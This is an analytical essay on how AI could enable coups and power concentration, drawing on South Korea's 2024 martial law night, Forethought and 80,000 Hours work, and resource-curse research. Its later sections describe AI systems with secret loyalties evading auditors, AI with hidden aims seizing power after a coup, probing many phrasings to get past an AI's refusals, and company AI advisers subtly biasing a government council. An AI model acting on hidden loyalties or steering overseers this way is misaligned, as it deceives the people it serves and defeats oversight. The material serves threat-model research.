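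A scattered network of cameras gives citizens some protection, because a ruler can't take it over by giving orders to a single agency, and a town can cancel its own contract. That protection shrinks as more of the cameras become searchable from one place. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas police officer had searched number-plate cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

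The type of regime may still matter, because the comparison covers only six systems with very different purposes, and Sania and colleagues left features that restrain misuse for later research. Officials formally dismantled only Amsterdam's system, after audits found bias and tests showed that it performed worse than the existing process. Lavender may no longer be in use, and the other four were still expanding. Amsterdam had also published far more about its system than most of the others had. Secrecy is a problem in democracies too, where trade-secret law can shield the biometric tools that companies sell to governments from public review (Veitch, 2025, *Algorithmic A-Legality*).

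Governments have also begun to use AI to identify people's political views. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Any such search is prone to false alarms, and foreign students can lose their visas without anyone proving that they committed a crime.

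Large numbers can still protect protesters, as happened in Hungary in 2025. In March, Orbán's government banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints. The organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June anyway. Cameras could have recorded many of their faces, but the police later announced that they would take no action against people for attending.

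## Replacing the soldiers and officials who can refuse

A camera can identify a protester, but somebody still has to arrest her, and if the crowd keeps growing, somebody has to decide whether to shoot. Soldiers and police can refuse. Officials more often stall, ask for the order in writing or tell a journalist. A ruler who plans something illegal can't be sure beforehand how many of these people will cooperate.

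Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that soldiers and police in an established democracy come from the population and mostly share its belief that elections should decide who governs, so anyone planning a coup has to expect many of them to refuse. AI systems doing the same work would have whatever loyalties someone built into them, and whoever chose those loyalties could take power without winning over the troops.

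### The price of a strong army

A ruler gives up some power even to soldiers who obey him. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) models the bargain between them. When only the army can defeat a mass uprising, officers can demand more independence and a say in policy, and threaten to intervene if the ruler breaks the deal. Svolik finds that military intervention is most likely when the threat of mass unrest is moderate. A ruler who faces little unrest can keep his army weak, and one who faces constant unrest gives the officers most of what they want. When the threat is moderate, the army is strong enough to endanger the ruler, but he still hopes to refuse its demands.

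The secret police can also bargain with the ruler. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski show how agents who stop opponents from organising can use their position to take some of the benefits of power for themselves.

A ruler who could use machines to put down protests would no longer need to make these bargains with the army. The ruler would still depend on the people who maintain and update the machines, so some of the army's bargaining power would pass to engineers and suppliers. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay and watch than 100,000 soldiers, but one engineer who could disable all the machines would be a greater threat to the ruler than any single soldier.

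### How officers choose sides

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied every known coup attempt between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power*, and interviewed officers who had lived through some of them. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most told him that they had picked the side they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

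Coup plotters try to convince other officers that the result is already settled. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined.

A small example shows why the bluff matters. Suppose an officer gains 1 if he joins a coup that wins, and loses 4 if he joins one that fails, because he goes to prison. If he stays loyal, he loses 1 when the coup wins and nothing when it fails. If he thinks the coup will win with probability *p*, he joins when

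$$p - 4(1-p) > -p$$

which means that *p* has to be above 2/3. If every officer puts the chance at 0.6, nobody joins and the coup fails. A convincing broadcast that raises their estimate to 0.7 brings them all in, and the coup wins without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

Plotters with robots that were certain to obey them would have support they did not need to bluff about. AI could also make a bluff about support more convincing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a scenario in which officers hack an AI adviser that most of the army uses, so that it tells all its users at once that the coup has broad support.

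### South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024

The opposition majority in South Korea's National Assembly was cutting President Yoon Suk Yeol's budget and had repeatedly tried to impeach his officials. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so Yoon's plan to rule by martial law depended on preventing 151 lawmakers from voting to lift it.

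The Korea Times' *How Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law unfolded* (2025) uses the indictment and investigation records to reconstruct the evening Yoon declared martial law. After 6:40 p.m., Yoon and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, met the heads of the national and Seoul police at a safe house and gave them written orders to blockade the Assembly. From 8 p.m. Yoon summoned ministers to his office. Six pleaded with him to stop, but Kim said it was too late because the military was already on standby. An eleventh minister arrived at 10:17, completing a quorum, and Yoon announced his decision and left the room. He went on television at 10:23 and declared martial law about four minutes later.

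Police then blocked the way into the Assembly. ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law, puts their number at about 1,900. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls, and others never got in.

The helicopters carrying troops to the Assembly needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused clearance three times, including at 10:46, because he couldn't get a clear answer about the purpose of the flight. The helicopters arrived at 11:40, about 40 minutes later than they would have if he had granted it.

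At 11:25 the army chief became martial law commander, and a decree banned the activities of the Assembly and political parties. Around midnight more than 200 soldiers moved in, and some broke windows to enter the main building. Yoon ordered commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out before enough of them arrived to vote.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to remove lawmakers, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki had similar orders and carried them out passively. Yoon also called Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, and told him to help the military arrest the people on a list, but Hong didn't. All seven members of the legal office at the military's counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Soldiers did enter the commission's headquarters, take the duty staff's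 phones and photograph the computer system.

At 1:02 a.m., 190 lawmakers, including 18 from Yoon's party (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), voted unanimously to end martial law. The government lifted it at about 4:30.

The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote to public resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively, according to the translated judgment in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). Australian Outlook's *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives more of the credit to citizens, some of whom stood in front of armoured vehicles. But a crowd can only hold up an armoured vehicle if its driver is unwilling to run people over, and police can still clear the road. In one case described in ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*, police moved the protesters away and ran beside the vehicle to keep its route open.

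Many people obeyed that night. Won praises the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, for ignoring orders to arrest lawmakers and trace people on a list. But Cho also sent police to the Assembly, and a year later the Constitutional Court removed him from his post for doing so (Star Tribune, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, 2025). One army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal director called the orders illegal, while others sent troops. Weeks later, presidential guards used human chains and barbed wire to stop investigators from arresting Yoon.

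### The same night with obedient machines

The table considers what might have happened if AI systems that obeyed the president had done each job.

| Step | Whose choice mattered | With an obedient system |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet meeting | Ministers | Little change, since Yoon ignored their objections |
| Sealing the Assembly | Police at the gates and walls | Drones could watch every wall, so fewer lawmakers would get in |
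| Clearing the helicopters | One colonel | Troops would land about 40 minutes earlier |
| Emptying the chamber | Soldiers and their commanders | Robots would remove lawmakers if they were capable of it |
| Tracing people on the lists | Police and intelligence chiefs | A search of phone locations could start at once |
| Seizing election servers | Military lawyers | Nobody would raise a legal objection |
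| Blocking vehicles | Citizens | The crowd would still be there, but the vehicles might not stop |
| Voting | Lawmakers | They could still vote, if enough of them got inside |
| Lifting martial law | The president, his cabinet and the army | Yoon could ignore the vote and keep his forces in place |

Only the lawmakers and the crowd would be certain to remain, and their power depended largely on how soldiers and police treated them. Even the vote bound Yoon only because others expected him to respect it. In 1952, a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

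Automation wouldn't always help a ruler. A clearance system that rejected every flight without a stated purpose would have rejected the helicopters too, perhaps more reliably than a tired colonel. Such a system would protect the Assembly as long as the president couldn't override it.

### The trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He appealed, prosecutors again asked for the death penalty, and the appeals court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

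Yoon is also serving a seven-year sentence that became final in July 2026. His offences include violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In December 2026 an appeals court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, in a case over drone flights into North Korea. The flights were meant to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

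Courts also imprisoned ministers and commanders, so the next South Korean officer who receives an order like this has a good reason to hesitate. The threat of prison can deter the people who build and command robots but not the robots themselves, and a ruler would have fewer people to persuade.

Trials need witnesses as well. The Constitutional Court questioned 16, and Kim Hyung-ki testified about the limits of a soldier's duty to obey. If machines had carried out the orders, much of the evidence would have been in their logs, which a president might be able to erase. Prosecutors accused Yoon of telling an army commander to delete records from secure military phones.

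### The argument for singular loyalty

Singular loyalty is the property of AI systems that openly obey one person or office and no wider set of rules. Forethought argues that it could let a head of state or senior officer stage a coup without human supporters, even in an established democracy. The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders restrains them.
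2. AI will become able to do these people's work, partly by controlling robots.
3. Armies and governments will use it widely, because their rivals do, because it is more efficient, or because leaders want more loyal staff.
4. Some of the systems they use will put a leader's orders above the law.
5. The leader won't have to automate everything, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop other forces from intervening.

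The events in South Korea support the claims about human reluctance and small forces. A few hundred soldiers were in a position to stop the vote, so a few hundred capable robots might have been enough if the rest of the army had stayed out. Singh's work suggests that the army might well have stayed out if officers had thought the matter was settled.

It is harder to show that a democracy would buy machines that obey the president over the law. Forethought accepts that armies will be cautious and that legislators, journalists and others will press for systems that follow the law. But it argues that the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a legitimate-sounding reason to demand obedience. Fear of war could also rush the purchase. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state but gives them no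 clear guidance for when the two conflict.

AI systems loyal to one person are a more straightforward danger in existing autocracies than in democracies, although less of the debate is about autocracies. A dictator already has power and needs the systems only to keep it. He can order systems that obey him, and there may be no independent legislature or court to object.

Civil servants are easier to replace with software than soldiers are, because their work doesn't require robots. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could order a tax inspection of every opposition donor while leaving his own donors alone. AI could also replace staff at bodies meant to check his power, such as an electoral commission.

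### The argument for secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty covertly serves one person or group while appearing to work for the people it is officially meant to serve. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely person to create one, though an official, an employee or a foreign government might also try.

Today a chief executive would need technical staff to give an AI system a hidden loyalty to him, and some of them would probably notice or object. The danger grows if AI takes over developing AI. An executive could then tell obedient systems inside the company to build the loyalty into their successors, which could pass it on to later ones. The loyalty might be several generations old by the time an army bought and tested a system.

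The argument also depends on the hidden loyalty going undetected. Auditors can examine a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training data. Forethought concedes that detection may improve along with concealment, but worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access. Researchers have built models that hide their aims in simple ways, which makes the idea credible, but this work doesn't show whether a hidden loyalty would still work in a coup after years of military use.

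Unlike singular loyalty, secret loyalty may benefit someone other than the ruler. A president might discover during his own coup that his AI army was secretly loyal to someone else. Fear of this could make rulers slower to replace human soldiers with AI.

### How much of the state still needs people

No army is known to have replaced its infantry with robots. In the war in Ukraine, drones have taken over much of the killing, but both sides have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Most drones have had a human pilot, and other people have repaired them, charged the batteries, fitted the explosives and driven everything to the front. Forethought said in April 2025 that all of its scenarios depended on AI much more capable than what existed then. Software has improved quickly since, but a coup without soldiers would also need machines that can hold a building.

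Robots may soon be cheap enough to replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025, mainly because fewer young men were reaching military age. An army short of recruits has good reasons to buy robots even if nobody is planning a coup.

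Mechanics and truck drivers could refuse to support a robot force, but their refusal would take longer to have an effect. A robot that nobody repairs may keep working for weeks, while the crisis in Seoul was decided in about two and a half hours. These workers are therefore a better check on a long dictatorship than on a sudden seizure of power.

Government offices have also kept people in charge of most decisions, and mainly use language models to search, summarise and draft. But a person who formally approves a decision can't always refuse it in practice. An official who has to work as fast as the analysts reportedly did when checking Lavender's targets in Gaza is unlikely to notice that an order is illegal. AI could therefore remove some of the restraint that officials place on a government long before it replaces them.

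### Separate agencies with separate systems

Yoon needed the police, the army, the counterintelligence command and the intelligence service, and people in all of them held back. Dividing a state's AI systems among several suppliers could preserve some of this protection, because a secret loyalty in one company's systems would then reach only part of the state. Forethought recommends this for military AI, and adds that buying robots from several manufacturers isn't enough if they all use the same company's AI to design them.

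Using different suppliers helps much less against singular loyalty, where AI systems all obey one person. Five agencies could use five unrelated systems, and every system would still obey the president if each contract made his orders final. To keep the agencies independent, some systems would have to answer to someone else, such as a court or a local commander.

A plotter might also hack the systems. Forethought argues that breaking into enough of them at once may be easier than it seems, because hurried designers might reuse the same software in most of an army's machines. A single flaw could then affect all of those machines.

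### Whether AI would refuse

AI companies already train models to refuse some requests, and could train them to refuse illegal orders. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, so a specialised military system might not behave the same way.

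Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Ten copies of one AI model, each as likely to refuse as a single officer, would probably all make the same decision. Replacing the ten officers with these copies would therefore lower the chance of at least one refusal from 89% to 20%. But a model that refused 99% of illegal orders would be a stronger check than the ten officers.

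A ruler could get around an AI system's refusals by privately testing different versions of an order. Plotters have to be careful which officers they approach, because an officer may report them, but someone with a private copy of the model could try 100 versions without anyone knowing. If each version had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 63%. Forethought also warns that military leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that other AI systems would accept.

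Forethought accepts that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable, because the plot would be riskier. But it argues that AI systems with hidden aims of their own might help with a coup and then take power for themselves.

The hardest orders would be those whose legality is disputed. According to the indictment, Kim Yong-hyun assured the head of counterintelligence three days before the declaration that the president had the authority to impose martial law and that nothing about it was illegal. A robot trained to obey all lawful orders would have had to judge that claim within minutes. Several military lawyers rejected it on the night of the declaration, but the Constitutional Court took 111 days to do so.

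## When the state no longer needs its citizens' work and taxes

A ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines would still have to pay for them. Most governments get much of their money by taxing people who work, so they have a reason to keep those people healthy, educated and willing to pay. If AI did most of the work, governments would need citizens less, and citizens might lose influence even in countries that still held elections.

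The argument starts from the claim that governments make concessions to people whose labour, taxes and military service they need. Automation then moves income from wages to profits, perhaps those of a few companies, and governments raise more of their revenue from those profits. This leaves citizens with little to withhold. If a strike cut wages by a tenth, a government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose 6% of its revenue, while one that gets 10% from them would lose 1%.

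### Why rulers have shared power

Many historians trace demands for representation in early modern England and France to kings' efforts to raise taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) reviews attempts to find the same pattern in the Middle East. In Kuwait and Qatar, governments became less accountable to merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad seems to have increased pressure for representation in the 1980s. But Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who thought that heavy taxation in the region had produced revolts but no pressure for democracy.

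*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) gives a different explanation for why nineteenth-century elites let more people vote. In the paper's model, the elite wants to prevent a revolution. It could give poor citizens money, but the danger of revolution usually passes, and then the elite has no reason to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson's related paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, describes the vote as a credible commitment because it lets the poor set future taxes themselves.

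Suppose, for example, that citizens can revolt only during a crisis, which happens one year in five. The elite can afford to pay each citizen 10 in a crisis year and pays nothing in other years, so each citizen gets an average of 2 a year. A successful revolution would be worth 8 a year to each citizen, but it has a 50% chance of success and a failed one brings nothing, so revolting is worth an average of 4 a year. Citizens who care about the long run will therefore revolt. If they had the vote, they would tax the elite enough to get 5 each every year, which is better than revolting, so the elite can prevent a revolution by extending the vote.

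If AI surveillance and policing cut the chance of a successful revolution to 20%, revolting would be worth only 1.6. The occasional payments would then be enough to prevent a revolt, and the elite could keep the vote to itself. If revolution became impossible, the elite wouldn't have to pay anything.

Citizens in this model have power because they can revolt, whether or not they pay tax. Losing their jobs might make them more willing to revolt, since they would have less to lose. So automation by itself might not weaken citizens much, but automation combined with effective repression is more dangerous than either alone. The model also explains how people gain the vote better than it explains how they might lose it. Granting the vote works as a commitment only while the vote is hard to take back, which also depends on what citizens could do if someone tried.

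### What oil did to democracy

No state has yet managed without its citizens' work, but some have needed little of their tax. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government relies largely on income from abroad, usually from oil, that only a few people help to produce.

Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its score five years later on a ten-point democracy scale. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and the state's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports, which take far more workers to produce, did not.

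The predicted effect was much larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Taxation seems to explain part of oil's effect on democracy. When Ross added the share of government revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding military spending shrank it by 6%. But the link between taxes and democracy appeared only with a one-year lag and faded with a lag of two or three years. That fits people protesting against a tax rise better than a slow loss of bargaining power over decades.

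Oil-rich countries may also differ from others in ways that Ross didn't measure, such as their colonial history. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, with data going back as far as 1800. They found no evidence that oil or minerals held back democracy. Ross himself reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used a similar method.

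In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918, and only four did as late as 1949, so researchers could learn little about oil's effects from most of the two centuries. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often, or five times as often when only larger producers are counted as oil states. The difference remained when they compared countries with their own past.

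Haber and Menaldo had also noted that most of the 53 resource-dependent countries they followed became more democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that this proves little without a comparison group, because countries without oil democratized faster.

They attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and began collecting the profits themselves. The timing fits this explanation, though many other things changed around 1980. Oil also doesn't have the same effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it.

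On balance, the evidence is good that oil money has helped existing autocracies survive since about 1980. Ross reached much the same conclusion in a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013). The evidence that oil turns established democracies into autocracies is much weaker.

### From oil to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed human labour to function. It says that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped prepare the way for democracy two generations later by investing in education. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to invest in education, and would lose less by taking rights away.

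A state could stop needing its citizens' work and taxes without anyone planning it. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and governments adopt AI because rival states might get ahead. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain what they mean. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In either case, people might lose influence to the AI systems themselves, so a ruler who welcomed automation could also lose power.

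*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses on the incentives of governments and companies. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools that eventually raise wages by $4 billion. If it taxes wages at 30%, it gets $1.2 billion back. If automation halves the gain in wages, the government gets back only $0.6 billion and loses money. It might still build the schools to win votes, but it would no longer have a financial reason to. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken these incentives more than oil did, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run them.

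The oil states of Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently a ruler can treat people whose taxes he doesn't need. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand births in 2010, and the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

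The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising built welfare states. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model and means that an autocrat's subjects can have some leverage even when he doesn't need their money. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would survive advanced AI, which could help a ruler find and stop people planning an uprising.

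The comparison with oil has another weakness. An oil state can sell its oil abroad, but AI companies also need customers at home. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Drago and Laine reply that companies could increasingly sell to each other, to governments and to the very rich. They may be right, but no modern economy has worked that way.

It also matters who collects the AI profits. Ross's measure of taxation included taxes on company profits, so a government that taxed private AI companies would look like an ordinary tax-raising state in his data. It would still depend on taxpayers, but perhaps only a few. Those companies could then demand concessions for themselves, much as merchants once did, and ordinary citizens would gain little. A government that owned the AI systems and kept the profits would be the closest parallel to an oil state after 1980.

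### Taxing capital and sharing it

One objection is that voters can choose to tax capital and share the money out, even if the economy no longer needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet parties in democracies compete hard for their votes. This shows that people can have political influence without working, at least where the rest of the population still works and the government can't easily ignore an election.

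Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people well off, but argue that it moves the problem to the state, because citizens who live on government payments have no other income if they offend the government, and the government no longer needs much from them. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI heavily to pay its citizens might fall behind others that don't. Neither reply shows that voters would fail, but both imply that the rules for such payments, and who can change them, would matter as much as their size.

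Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. It saved its oil money in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

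This is encouraging for rich democracies, provided their institutions are still strong when the money arrives. The United States is less reassuring than Norway was, because its legislature's constraints on the executive have recently weakened. Norway also gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has always needed its citizens to work, so its success doesn't show what would happen in a country that no longer needed them to.

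Governments could also help people own shares in AI companies directly. A citizen with her own shares would depend less on the goodwill of officials than one who received a monthly payment or had a notional stake in a fund that ministers controlled. She would still rely on courts to protect her shares, and owning them wouldn't make the government need her. Drago and Laine prefer developing technology that keeps people economically useful. This would preserve more of people's bargaining power, but it may be impossible if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at everything.

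All of this assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace most workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while AI still needed people to work alongside it, workers could become more productive and keep much of their leverage.

### Whether the shift has begun

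Workers' share of income has fallen in the United States, but it is hard to say how much AI has contributed. Workers in nonfarm businesses received 53.0% of the value of what they produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to a preliminary estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

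Much of the decline came before generative AI was in wide use. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that labour's share of US income in 2022 was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to his abstract, quoted in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026). The official share has kept falling since then, including a drop of 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (FRED, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

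Haver Analytics' adjusted measure of the labor share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. Using data up to early 2026, Haver concludes that a further fall caused by AI "hasn't happened yet". Its measure leaves out taxes on production and imports. The official measure includes them, so higher tariffs can lower the official share even if no worker loses a job to a machine.

Recent figures are also revised as better data arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9%, but it must have raised that figure later, because it now lists 53.0% as the record low. Over the year to the third quarter, hours worked rose by 0.2% and real hourly pay by 1.0%, so American workers earned more in total, but output grew faster than their pay.

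There is even less sign of a shift in government revenue. All corporate taxes together made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. They suggest watching for tax systems that start to resemble those of resource states. Saudi Arabia, for example, gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. There don't seem to be any published figures for how much tax governments collect from AI companies. These companies may pay little tax on profits while they are spending heavily on data centres, so if AI did cut wages soon, governments could lose wage taxes before taxes on AI profits replaced them. Governments would then, for a while, need their remaining taxpayers more than they do now.

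## How an executive and its AI overseers can escape supervision

Courts, legislatures and auditors could still restrain a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes. They would have to find out what the executive was doing, understand it, and step in in time to stop it. AI could make each of these steps harder, even if no one staged a coup.

An executive might have much better AI than the people who oversee it. It might keep its systems' actions secret, or act so fast that courts rule only after the damage is done. And if civil servants rely on AI models to do their work, new leaders could change how the whole administration behaves by changing the models' settings.

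### How supervisors fall behind

A legislative committee investigating a defence contract may have only a few staff to read the files and notice what is missing. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that capable AI is like extra workers. Some organisations would in effect become 10 or 100 times larger, while those without access stayed the same size. A ministry with that advantage could answer every question plausibly, and the committee would have no way to test the answers.

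A committee with the same AI as the ministry could read a million pages of records that it would once have had to ignore, so the problem is unequal access to AI. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for 80,000 Hours, points out that companies already use some models they haven't released to the public. Access could narrow further as models become more dangerous. There are good reasons to restrict a model that can break into computer systems, but giving access to intelligence agencies and not to auditors would make access more unequal.

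Secrecy is most harmful when it covers an AI system's instructions. If a system selects people for tax inspections, an auditor who sees only individual inspections may find a good reason for each one. She needs the system's instructions, or the records of people it did not select, to learn that it picks opposition donors more often. Officials can classify this information, and companies can withhold it as a trade secret. Hadshar adds that AI systems replacing officials may have no good way to blow the whistle.

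*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail because information arrives late or action comes at the wrong time. The paper is about control in general, but courts have the same problem. If an agency updates its system every month and a lawsuit takes a year, the judges will rule on a version that is 12 updates old. A court can limit this by suspending the system at the start of the case, or by ruling on whether the agency may automate such decisions at all. Voters have fewer options, and 80,000 Hours warns that very fast AI progress could leave election cycles too slow to have much influence.

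### The fictional Oversight Council

A government might try to close these gaps by creating a specialised supervisor. But that supervisor could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve those it should be supervising. Hadshar's article includes an invented scenario about this.

In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds AI that can do research as well as human scientists. Chinese competitors are close behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

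By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox that would give the new company 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal fails. The council's AI systems all run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, in ways that less advanced models can't detect. By 2035 the two companies' systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other council members learn, so the executives don't need to seize the council openly, though they could.

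The advice could matter more than the seats. With three votes, Apex needs two of the other six for a majority. If each of those six members has an independent 20% chance of siding with Apex, it wins 34% of the time. A fourth seat would raise that to 67%. If Apex kept three seats but its AI advisers raised each member's chance of agreeing to 50%, it would win 89% of the time, and outsiders would see no change in the council's membership.

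Some parts of the story resemble things that already happen, and others are guesses about future technology:

| Step | What already happens | What is speculative |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | AI helps researchers | That it matches human scientists by 2029 and then improves very rapidly |
| A secret council runs US AI | Governments run classified programmes with companies | That rival companies' work all comes under one body |
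| Apex supplies the council's tools | Governments buy AI from companies they supervise | That one company supplies nearly everything |
| Insiders have the best AI | Companies use unreleased models | That the gap stays large for years |
| Biased advice saves the merger | Officials rely on forecasts they can't fully check | That nobody outside Apex can detect the bias |
| The companies filter all major information | Many people get news through a few companies | That no independent source remains |

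The last step is probably the least likely, because foreign governments and excluded companies would have strong reasons to expose what was happening. 80,000 Hours also lists ways that power could stay spread out, including strong competition between AI companies and greater transparency in government. Hadshar says she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level. In a survey she cites, leading AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all human tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116.

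A supervisor can be captured even without superhuman AI. One that has to use a company's models to evaluate that company is already in a weak position.

### Rules that a later government can exploit

Honest supervisors could also build a system that their successors misuse, most simply by changing a setting. Suppose a model scores charities for signs of fraud and sends any with a score above 80 to investigators. A new minister could lower the threshold to 60 for one type of charity, and every office would apply the change the next morning without a memo that officials could leak.

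Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that leaders could abuse such a system even without changing its rules. Language models give uncertain answers, so an agency that uses them has to translate broad laws into fixed tests and thresholds. Each proposed action then either passes review or gets a flag. Peterson calls this boundary the alignment surface. (The term has nothing to do with AI alignment in its usual sense.)

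Fixed tests help auditors because a clear violation triggers a flag and leaves a record. But if a later government wants to turn a regulator against its opponents, insiders can submit a draft order, see why the system flags it, and revise it until it passes. Each order may be arguably legal, even though the orders together weaken the opposition.

Peterson's model gives the chance that at least one such attempt works. Let *ρ* be the chance that a draft passes review and would weaken a check on the executive, and *ψ* the chance that it then stays in force long enough to matter. If insiders can try *M* drafts in each of *N* procedures, independently of one another, the chance of at least one success is

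$$1-(1-\rho\psi)^{MN}$$

If *ρ* = 0.02 and *ψ* = 0.5, each draft has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one draft succeeds is about 10% with ten drafts in one procedure, and 87% with ten drafts in each of 20 procedures. Limiting insiders to two drafts per procedure would cut the 87% to 33%. If courts instead halved an order's chance of surviving, it would fall to 63%. The formula could understate the danger, because a trick that works in one agency may also work in others that use similar software.

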